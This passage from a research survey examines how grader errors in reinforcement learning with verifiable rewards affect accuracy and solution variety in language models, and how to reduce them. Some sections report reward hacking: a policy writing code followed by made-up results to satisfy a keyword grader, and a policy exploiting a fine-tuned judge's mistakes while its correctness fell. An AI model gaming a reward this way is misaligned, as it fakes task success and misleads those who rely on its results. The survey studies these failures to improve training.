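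The measured gains on the other three tests may be too low, however, because Prime Verifier scored those tests. Training with that checker alone rewarded the model only for answers in forms the checker accepts. Training with TinyV could also reward forms that Prime Verifier rejects, and the model would then lose marks on these tests for correct answers. A language model scored HardVerify-Math, so this problem shouldn't arise there.

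The study doesn't show whether the loss was permanent. The models went through the questions 12 times, and the TinyV runs were ahead at almost every step. But in the first run, the gap in the share of questions that gave a usable signal narrowed over time, so longer training might have narrowed the accuracy gap too. The loss would also probably be smaller on ordinary training data, since the checker had already failed on every question used here.

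### Flipping rewards on purpose

Several other studies reverse some of a reliable grader's rewards. This creates both false negatives and false positives, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of false negatives alone.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed every reward on a random share of questions, so that correct rollouts got 0 and wrong ones got 1. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. At 50%, the rewards carried no information and training failed.

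The errors in this experiment probably never hit the same question twice, because at 128 questions per step, the 150 steps shown would cover only about a third of the 57,000 questions. A real checker that can't parse intervals, however, would fail on the same questions every time they came up.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. They reversed the rewards of whole groups of rollouts and redrew the errors each time a problem came up. Late in training, Qwen3-8B's average score was within 1 point of the error-free run's 89.0% at every error rate up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at a 20% error rate the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

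Reversing the rewards of single rollouts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the final scores were:

| Rewards reversed | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Whole groups | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Single rollouts | 86.3% | 83.5% |

The last GLM4 figure comes from one run and the last Qwen figure from two. They are still evidence against the expectation of Lv and colleagues, who decided not to reverse single rewards because they thought doing so would only slow convergence.

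GRPO's comparison within groups probably explains the difference. If all eight rollouts are correct and the grader rejects all of them, every advantage is 0 and the error does no harm. If it rejects only one, the update strongly penalizes that rollout, as shown earlier. Groups like this become more common as the model improves, so isolated errors keep disturbing a model that has already learned the answer.

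False negatives that hit whole groups do less harm than these experiments suggest. Plesner and colleagues show that if a grader rejects every correct rollout in a group but accepts no wrong ones, the error removes the difference in reward between correct and wrong rollouts but doesn't reverse it. Random errors of this kind are like dropping some of the questions from each batch, but the model loses more if the grader's errors remove the same questions every time.

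El Mansouri and colleagues reversed rewards one response at a time and found much larger losses in some models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. The training ran for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without the usual clipping of updates. When the researchers restored clipping in a short test, accuracy with the faulty rewards rose by about 6 points, so the training setup may explain part of the losses.

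### Do false positives cost more?

Rad and colleagues compared the two kinds of error most directly, by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with different graders. One grader rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones. Another accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. Both graders have a J of 0.3, so they are equally informative by that measure. The model started at 12.8% correct and reached 16.0% with the false negatives and 14.6% with the false positives, averaged over five runs each. It reached 20.8% with a faultless grader.

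The difference is small, but the theory predicts it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most programs are wrong, a grader with only false negatives gives almost everything a 0, so the standard deviation is small and the few rewards have a large effect. False positives raise the standard deviation and weaken the signal. With 85% of programs wrong, the equation predicts learning at 52% of normal speed with false negatives and 25% with false positives. The actual gains in accuracy were 40% and 23% of the gain with a faultless grader.

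By the same equation, random false negatives do more harm than random false positives once more than half of the responses are correct. Rad and colleagues cite the rates they derived for late training to support their result, but those rates favour a grader with only false positives.

The arithmetic experiments don't show a consistent ranking either. Qwen reached 84.1% when the grader rejected half of the correct answers at random, and 82.2% when it accepted half of the wrong ones. OLMo did much worse with false negatives (80.0%) than with false positives (87.4%). The equation doesn't explain OLMo's result, because for a model that starts at 16% correct, it predicts that the run with false negatives will stay ahead until both reach about 84%. Gupta and Joshi treat it as established that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J, but there is little evidence for this when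 errors are random.

The case that grader errors lower final accuracy is much stronger when the errors are systematic. Qwen's final accuracy on the sums was 64.3% with the grader that accepted any response containing "Certainly", but 0.6% with one that accepted any response containing "python", because the model learned to write code followed by a made-up result. Both graders produced false positives, which a policy has an incentive to trigger as often as it can, whereas false negatives give it an incentive to avoid the trigger, which it can do while still giving correct answers.

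Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they used language models to predict test results instead of running the tests. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one also predicted more false passes. The policy's score peaked at 70.4% when it was trained with the smaller judge and 87.1% with the larger one. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges also differed in other ways.

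### Why the studies disagree

Training time explains part of the disagreement. If false negatives make learning half as fast, their effect will look like a permanent loss when training stops early, and like a harmless delay when it continues long after a run without false negatives has levelled off. Developers have limited computing time, so a long enough delay lowers the accuracy they reach, even if the model would in theory catch up with more training.

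A KL penalty can make the loss of accuracy permanent, as explained earlier, and Gupta and Joshi offer this as one reason for the large losses that El Mansouri and colleagues found. The penalty can't explain much of the loss in the TinyV experiments, where it was too weak to matter.

More likely, the policy there had no easy way to avoid the rejections. In the arithmetic experiments, a single change of format or language was enough to pass the grader on every question. Prime Verifier fails for dozens of reasons, and the form it will accept depends on the stored answer. The policy never sees that answer, so it can't know whether to write "odd" or "any odd number of participants". Xu and colleagues found that the share of wrongly rejected rollouts stayed high throughout training, so their models evidently didn't learn to avoid the rejections.

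If the reference answer is wrong, no correct response will earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers in mathematics with a model's own mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced. As with the database questions discussed earlier, false negatives caused only part of this loss.

The choice of model may matter as much as any of this. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far fewer errors than Qwen2.5-7B, and Gupta and Joshi describe the Llama model's training as collapsing when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. Lv and colleagues also trained the Qwen model by rewarding phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%, but later fell as its reasoning grew too long to finish.

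In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems during its original training. It could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a model that improves this much with random rewards is a poor test of how much grading errors matter.

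Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The tasks are mostly mathematical, and the models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to the largest current models.

Results on open-ended questions suggest that training tolerates less grader error there. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on requests for advice and help, using learned graders of different accuracy. A grader that picked the better of two responses 75% of the time trained the model almost as well as one that did so 85% of the time, but a 65% accurate grader produced a clearly worse model. That grader also scored most responses near the middle of the scale, so its errors may not be the only cause.

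### What an accuracy curve hides

On the decimal sums, Qwen scored 85.2% after training with the grader that rejected the formula code and 85.1% after training with the grader that required it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two models, although the first had learned to avoid the code and the second had presumably learned to include it every time.

This hardly matters for the formula code. The switch to Chinese is a bigger change, and the accuracy curve doesn't show it either, because the faultless grader checked only the number in the box. Someone who asked a question in English and couldn't read the working would not consider this a full recovery.

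The false-negative rate can also be misleading. With the ban on English, it started near 100% and fell quickly, so a developer who measured it only at the end of training could conclude that the grader had always been reliable.

Some habits that models pick up this way are useful. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in a box because the Math-Verify checker expected one, which makes the answer easier to find. Other habits are useless outside training, like reproducing the exact wording of the pandas warning.

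None of these experiments used a grader that rejected a valid method. If one did, and the model knew another method, accuracy could recover as it did on the sums even though the model had stopped using the rejected method. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often the model uses each method before and after training, or include test problems that are hard to solve without the rejected method.

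## Do false negatives narrow the range of solutions a model produces?

False negatives probably narrow the range when they mostly affect one style of solution. No published experiment seems to have isolated this effect, which is hard to do because reinforcement learning narrows the range even when the grader makes no mistakes. On one benchmark with exact grading, a model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

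### A repetitive policy can score as well as a varied one

Suppose a problem can be solved by two correct methods, one using algebra and the other a diagram. One policy always uses algebra, another uses each method half the time, and neither makes mistakes. Both earn an average reward of 1, the highest possible.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state this as a theorem. Training tries to maximise the total probability that the policy gives to correct responses:

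J(π) = sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses y to question x

If a policy produces only correct responses, J is 1 however it divides the probability among them. Such a policy therefore cannot increase J by using another method, even if it has collapsed onto one.

This explains why training doesn't protect variety, but not why variety disappears. Lochab and colleagues trace the loss to sampling. Suppose the policy uses algebra in 60% of its rollouts and diagrams in 20%, and gets the other 20% wrong. A group of eight then contains 4.8 algebra solutions and 1.6 diagram solutions on average. Every correct rollout gets the same advantage, but there are three times as many algebra rollouts to reinforce. Algebra pulls further ahead, so the next group contains even more of it. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two methods, the expected change in log(p₁/p₂) from one update is

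η · K · a · (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the learning rate, K is the number of rollouts and a is the advantage of a correct rollout. The change is positive whenever the first method is ahead, and it grows with the lead. Once the second method's probability is far below 1/K, most groups don't contain it at all, and it is unlikely to recover.

Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The output with the highest starting probability ended up with most of the probability. When all three started with equal probability, chance differences in the early samples determined which one became dominant.

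Theorists disagree about whether the expected update favours the correct solution that the model already samples most, though both sides predict that variety will shrink. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), a solution's relative growth under GRPO depends only on its advantage, so the expected update leaves the ratio between two correct solutions unchanged, and only chance in sampling moves it. In the equations of Rad and colleagues and those of Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), relative growth also depends on how often the policy samples the solution, so the expected update favours the more common one. Sinha, Elango and Liu's paper, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that collapse occurs even with perfect exploration and no noise.

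### Updates that miss the rare method

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare method. Let μ be the probability of a correct rollout, τ the probability of a correct rollout that uses the rare method, and N the group size. The chance that the group has mixed rewards but no example of the rare method is

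(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 50% and τ = 5%, this is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight (a common size) and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is lower for very small groups because they often have uniform rewards, and for large groups because they usually include the rare method.

In a simulation with 10,000 correct actions among 128,000, the total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on fewer correct actions. So a rare correct action can lose probability while the policy becomes more accurate. Language models showed a similar pattern on the AIME 2025 competition. Training with groups of eight gave higher single-attempt accuracy than training with groups of two, but lower pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

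Plyusov and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to questions that the policy mostly answers correctly. With groups of eight, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### Counting solution modes with ModeBench

To measure the loss directly, a researcher has to decide when two correct responses are really different. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench in which a program decides. It has five kinds of problem:

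| Task | Two correct responses are different modes if they |
|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that neighbours differ | assign different colours |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | use different calculations, ignoring the order of terms |
| Write a Python function that returns factors | return different factors for the test inputs |
| Solve an equation by choosing operations | pass through different intermediate equations |
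| Plan a meal within dietary limits | use different ingredients |

Their main measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different modes. If qᵢ is the share of correct responses that use mode i, this is 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …). For example:

- Two modes used equally often give 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.
- Two modes used 90% and 10% of the time give 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.

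This number doesn't rise just because the model is right more often, as a count of distinct correct answers does. It also converts into an "effective number" of modes, which is 2 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on all five tasks with three training algorithms, using five runs for each combination. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The drop from 73 to as few as 22 Python problems solved in several ways came from training with Dr. GRPO. A program checked every answer exactly, so false negatives are an unlikely explanation.

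Results on ordinary mathematics are similar, but the cause is less clear. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports three measures of variety among a Qwen model's correct responses to six mathematical benchmarks. All three were lower after GRPO on every benchmark. If the training used an ordinary answer checker, its false negatives could have contributed to the decline.

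Seven leading models from 2026 also showed little variety on ModeBench, with fewer than 1.5 effective modes each, although some problems have hundreds of solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder graph problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but its eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts didn't produce most of the known solutions. The researchers couldn't test these models before and after reinforcement learning, so the narrowness may have causes other than that training.

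ModeBench's prompts call for a final answer without an explanation, so the benchmark can't detect differences in unstated reasoning. In the graph and meal tasks, a new mode is a different answer, not a different method. The Python results depend more than the others on the definition of a mode.

### Practising each solution equally

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose mode replay as a remedy. When the policy finds a correct solution of a new mode, the training program stores it. The policy then trains equally on all the stored modes for a problem, regardless of how often each one appears in new rollouts.

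On the smallest model trained, combining replay with an algorithm called MaxRL raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and gave 1.9 times as many effective modes. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO also improved both measures. When the policy practised each mode in proportion to how often it had found that mode, rather than equally, it kept about 0.6 fewer modes per graph problem. Replay doesn't require more rollouts, but it adds training updates.

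A KL penalty can also preserve variety. Averaged over three tasks, it reduced accuracy more than replay did for the same variety, although it did better on the Python and meal tasks, where the original model's outputs were already varied.

d'Aliberti and colleagues didn't test replay with a faulty grader. It should help if a grader rejects a mode only some of the time, because a single accepted example is enough to store the mode. If the grader always rejects the mode, replay never stores it, and the policy practises only its competitors.

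Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, use another method to preserve variety: they add a bonus to GRPO for correct responses that the policy rarely produces. They found more distinct strategies on commonly solved problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. But only responses that the grader accepts can earn the bonus, so it doesn't protect correct responses that the grader wrongly rejects.

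### Does the model forget the other methods?

A model may stop producing a method because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separated these possibilities using Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution starts with 4 × and another with 5 −.

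They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 new problems.

| Training step | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

Training widened the range of solutions at first, because the original model rarely wrote a valid answer at all. After step 50, accuracy rose and the range shrank. (Zhou and Li describe the rise in accuracy from step 50 to step 275 as more than fiftyfold, but their figures give less than sixfold.)

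The researchers then looked at openings that the trained model seldom chose. Without help, it produced a valid solution with a given one of these openings in 1.8% of attempts. When they wrote the opening for it, as in "Let me try: 4 *", it succeeded in 21.2%. With the same help, the model from step 50 had succeeded in only 11.3%. So the model got better at completing solutions with these openings during training, even though it mostly stopped choosing them.

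Even when given the opening, the model failed in nearly four out of five attempts, so starting is not the only difficulty. Zhou and Li found that finishing became a second difficulty on longer mathematical problems. But they also recovered some of the lost solutions without any training, by blending some of the final model's later layers with the weights from step 50. This increased the share of solutions found by 37%, with no loss of accuracy on a single attempt. A method that a faulty grader has discouraged might also remain in the model's weights.

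### The pass@k debate

Yue and colleagues started a debate in 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what it could already do.

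Chen and colleagues offered another explanation in June 2026. If one of eight rollouts on a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but still concentrates probability on the favoured solutions, which they call overtraining. Between epochs 5 and 20, a Qwen model's average single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

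They also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in pass@k therefore shows that losses outweigh gains, and the model may still have learned to solve some new problems.

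Updating only on problems where every sampled response was rejected could backfire if the checker produces false negatives. These updates can only make rejected responses less likely, so the policy would learn to avoid any correct response that the checker had wrongly rejected. Ordinary GRPO would ignore these problems, since every response in the group has a reward of 0.

Pass@k is also an indirect measure of variety. It can stay near 100% while a model repeats one solution, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the graph problems. It can fall for reasons unrelated to variety, as Plyusov and colleagues found with mazes that each had only one correct path.

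### What false negatives could add

In the earlier calculation with two styles, a higher rejection rate lowered a style's advantage. Sampling also favors the more common style, so the combined effect depends on which style the grader rejects.

Return to the policy that uses algebra 60% of the time and diagrams 20%. Under the theory of Lochab and colleagues, the push on each method is its probability multiplied by its average advantage. Extending their formula to a faulty grader gives these values, before any division by the standard deviation:

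| Grader | Push on algebra | Push on diagrams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | +0.120 | +0.040 | +0.080 |
| Rejects 40% of correct diagram solutions | +0.168 | −0.024 | +0.192 |
| Rejects 40% of correct algebra solutions | +0.024 | +0.088 | −0.064 |

When the grader rejects diagram solutions, algebra's lead over diagrams grows 2.4 times as fast. If the grader rejected algebra solutions instead, diagrams would become more common, and variety would increase for a while. Once diagrams outnumbered algebra, both sampling and the grader would favour them, and variety would fall again.

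If this is right, false negatives may mainly change which solution survives training. Comparing final variety could miss this completely, because a policy that always uses algebra and one that always uses diagrams both score 0 for variety. Rad and colleagues' "rate, not fate" conclusion doesn't cover this case, because their theory assumes that all correct modes face the same rejection rate, so the mode that is most common at the start wins.

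### The direct evidence

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which models trained on decimal sums stopped using a format or language that the grader rejected. Ordinary collapse probably doesn't explain the loss of the format, because the researchers chose one that was common in models trained with a faultless grader. So false negatives can eliminate a way of writing an answer that would otherwise survive. However, the study didn't measure how varied the models' solutions were, and the grader never rejected a method of calculation.

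Real checkers can also reject one style far more often than another. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave models the same school mathematics problems in three languages and graded the answers by exact match. Of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, the checker rejected 64.2% on the Japanese questions, 12.2% on the English and 7.3% on the Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers were in angle brackets, as in <18>.

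This difference is larger than the 40 points assumed in the table above. But when the researchers trained a model with the exact-match checker, the gap in grading errors between languages stayed high even as true accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%. The policy apparently hadn't learned to avoid all the rejected formats, so such formats don't always disappear as quickly as they did with the decimal sums. This study didn't measure variety either.

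Wrong reference answers can lower pass@k. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as references in training, pass@k fell below that of the original model for every k above 1. But training with these references also rewarded wrong answers, so false negatives may not be the cause.

Gupta and Joshi's main table of training results lists changes in accuracy, reward or cheating, but not in the variety of correct solutions. No published experiment seems to have varied the false-negative rate by solution style and then measured that variety.

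### Rewards that favour familiar text

Many developers also train models with a learned reward, often from a model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Such a reward can discourage unusual responses without grading them as wrong. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research finding that annotators tend to favour text to which a language model assigns high probability, even among equally correct responses. A reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would therefore reproduce this preference, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove it.

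Language models used as judges have a similar bias. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that judges sometimes preferred a response with familiar knowledge to one that followed the instruction precisely. Judges also seem to prefer their own writing, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself found that training after the initial stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text the model prefers as a judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that reward models may favour the recognisable styles of the models that wrote their training data.

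GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so it can turn even a small preference of this kind into a strong training signal, as it can with rubric scores.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example responses preserved variety but training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, the models' answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. TruthfulQA may be a poor test of harmful narrowing, since many of its factual questions have only one right answer.

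A preference for predictable text is sometimes reasonable, because improbable text is often incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, rather than less. A preference for familiar wording isn't necessarily a bias against unusual methods, since a new proof can be written in ordinary prose.

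### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A good test would use problems with exactly two correct methods that a program can tell apart. ModeBench's equation task could be adapted for this. To solve 2(x + 3) = 14, the model can divide both sides by 2 and then subtract 3, or it can expand the bracket, subtract 6 and divide by 2. The model would write out its steps, and the program would check them and record which method the model used.

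Before the experiment, the researchers would train the model on examples until it used each method in about 40% of its responses and got the remaining 20% wrong. They would also check that it was equally reliable with both methods, since a difference in reliability might by itself lead training to favor one.

The grader would then always accept correct solutions that use one method and reject 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of correct solutions that use the other, depending on the run. The 0% runs would be the control, with a faultless grader. In half of the other runs, the researchers would swap the methods, in case the model had a hidden preference for one. A further set of runs would spread the same number of rejections over both methods, to separate the effect of targeting one method from the effect of a weaker learning signal.

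Each setting would need several runs, because the policy may collapse onto one method even with a faultless grader. If the two methods start out equally common, each should be the one that remains about half the time, so a single run in which the rejected method disappeared would prove little. If it disappeared in all ten runs at a given false-negative rate, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

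After training, a faultless grader would score the model's responses to new problems. The researchers would report accuracy, ModeBench's measure of variety, and the share of correct responses that used each method. They would need the shares because the variety measure alone doesn't show which methods the model still uses.

An easier version could use long and short answers instead of two methods. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already describes four reward functions for mathematics, each of which accepts correct answers only within its own range of lengths, and combines them to encourage variety. Training with only one of them would show how far a policy abandons correct answers of other lengths, though it would provide less evidence about methods.

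The second part of the experiment would test whether a lost method returns after the grader is repaired. From the same point in training, one copy of the model would continue with the faulty grader and another with a faultless one. The theory of Lochab and colleagues predicts that the method won't return by itself, because the faultless grader rewards both methods equally and the model already uses the surviving one much more often. If the lost method had fallen to 1% of answers, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers would contain it.

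In models that handle images as well as text, *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that the variety of reasoning fell sharply within the first 20 steps of GRPO. The timing of a repair to the grader could therefore make a large difference. An experiment could test this by repairing the grader after 20 steps in some runs and after several hundred in others.

If the method didn't return, they could supply its first step, as Zhou and Li did, to see whether the model could still finish it. They could also use mode replay to give another copy of the model a few stored examples. If that brought the method back, a developer who found a grading error late in training could repair the damage without restarting.

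## How can false negatives be reduced, and what does it cost?

The best-supported way to reduce an answer checker's false negatives is to have a small language model recheck the answers the checker rejects. In two studies, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points and made training 6% slower in one and 26% slower in the other. Other methods adjust the training update or do without a checker, but they help less when a correct answer has an unusual form. Any grader that accepts more correct answers may also accept more wrong ones, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors.

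### Better rules, references and questions

The remedy that needs the least compute is a better set of rules, which takes almost none to run. In tests by Huang and colleagues, switching from a checker that compares text to one that parses LaTeX removed almost half of the false negatives.

When the reference answer is wrong, better rules can't help, and a judge that compares responses with the same reference may repeat the error. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the references was the only remedy shown to work. This is slow when people do it by hand, as Zhu and Kang did for the database questions.

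A developer could also avoid the problem by training only on questions with easily checked answers, such as plain numbers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR. The table compares the average accuracy of models trained on these questions with that of models trained on 5,000 questions whose answers are hard to check.

| Training questions and grader | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
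|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, rules only | 49.2% | 56.6% |
| Hard to check, rules only | 51.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard to check, rules and TinyV | 54.5% | 60.0% |

Avoiding the false negatives worked slightly worse than tolerating them. Both models lost about 6 or 7 points on HardVerify-Math, a test of questions whose answers are hard to check. The two sets of questions differ in source and difficulty, so the checker may not explain the whole gap. But a model that never practises questions with complicated answers will probably be worse at them.

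### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a judge model needs to check only the answers they reject. This saves time and keeps the judge from rejecting easy correct answers that the rules accept. Huang and colleagues found that small judges sometimes overthink simple cases and make this mistake.

TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues trained on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Some of the correct answers were real false negatives, and others had been rewritten in a different form by a larger model. TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then outputs "True" or "False" without any reasoning. They also built a version that reasons first, but it was too slow for training. The standard version added only 6% overhead to training and produced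 the gains of nearly three points described earlier.

Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face checker with a small DeepSeek reasoning model that was not specially trained as a judge. The model wrote out its reasoning, which slowed its verdicts, and training took 25.7% longer. Average accuracy on six mathematical tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and the gain persisted with more training. On general science questions, where rule-based checking misses about half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

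The compute needed for a judge to recheck rejected answers depends on how many the rules reject. Early in training, most answers are wrong, so the judge has to read nearly every answer. The compute needed should fall as the policy improves.

### How accurate does the judge have to be?

A second opinion removes some false negatives but adds some false positives. Suppose the judge recovers a share s of the wrongly rejected answers and accepts a share t of the wrong answers it sees. The change in J, the measure of how well a grader separates correct from wrong responses, is then

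FNR · s − (1 − FPR) · t

In the invented example at the start, the checker rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. If the judge recovers half of those rejected correct answers, J rises only if the judge accepts fewer than about 5% of the wrong answers. If the checker had rejected 70% of correct answers, the judge could accept up to about 36% of the wrong ones before J fell. So a judge that improves a checker with many false negatives can lower J when added to a checker with few.

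The judge used by Huang and colleagues narrowly passes this test. On DeepScaleR, where the checker's false-negative rate was 6%, the judge recovered about half of the wrongly rejected answers. Judging by their other figures, it also accepted 1% to 2% of the wrong answers. J would then rise by only 0.01 or 0.02, which seems too little to explain a gain of 2.3 points. The judge may have helped more by accepting correct rollouts on questions where the checker had rejected all of them. The reported scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so part of the gain could be luck.

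A judge that looks better on a fixed set of answers can also work worse in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge to recognise correct answers and then used it in a new run:

| Judge added to the rules | False negatives recovered | Share of its acceptances that were right | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| Small reasoning model | 49% | 68% | 57.3% |
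| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 62% | 73% | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned judge was better on both measures, but the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The 55.6% figure is from before that decline.

### A much better checker that added 0.8 points

xVerify is a family of models trained to check answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

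One explanation is that the policies trained with Math-Verify had already avoided some false negatives by learning to box their answers. Recognising unboxed answers doesn't help if the policy no longer writes them. The policies in the TinyV experiments couldn't adapt so easily, which may be why a second check helped them more.

A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how much it would improve training. A developer could get a better estimate by taking responses from late in a run and counting how many correct ones the current checker still rejects. If there are few, a better checker would have little left to fix, though some styles may already have disappeared from the model's responses.

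xVerify may still be a safer choice than other judges. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a version that gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a much stronger judge throughout training, and accuracy didn't collapse. They recommend judges of this kind over ones that reason in writing. TinyV also answers directly, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

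### Correcting the average reward

If a developer knows how often the grader makes mistakes, the training algorithm can correct for them. Cai and colleagues derived two ways to do this, which they call backward and forward corrections.

Suppose a checker rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Correct responses then earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.05, when they should earn 1 and 0. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

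(r − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.05/0.75, or −0.07. The averages are now what they should be:

- Correct responses earn 0.80 × 1.27 − 0.20 × 0.07 = 1.
- Wrong responses earn 0.05 × 1.27 − 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.

The correction raises the reward for correct responses that the checker accepted, but does not restore the reward for those the checker rejected. A rejected correct response now receives −0.07, the same as a rejected wrong one.

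The formula divides by J, so it becomes unstable when the grader is poor and J is close to zero. At a J of 0.1, the two corrected rewards are 10 points apart, and a single random grading error can dominate an update.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It changes the weight of each response in the update so that the average update points in the right direction, even if it is too small. One way to do this is to give accepted responses a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − FNR). In the example, these are +0.2 and −0.8:

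- Correct responses get 0.80 × 0.2 − 0.20 × 0.8 = 0 on average.
- Wrong responses get 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75 on average.

On average, the update lowers the probability of wrong responses and has no direct effect on correct ones. Correct responses still become more likely because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. The two averages differ by 0.75, which is J, so a poor grader makes the update smaller, not unstable. This fits the finding by Cai and colleagues that the forward version works better when errors are frequent.

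### Estimating the false-negative rate during training

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules rejected, which they call an appeal mechanism. According to Gupta and Joshi, a sample of about 10% is enough.

Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 rollouts and reject 600. The small model rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and finds 10 correct, which suggests about 100 correct answers among all 600. If nearly all the accepted answers are right, there are about 500 correct answers in total, and the rules reject about 100 of them, a false-negative rate of about 20%.

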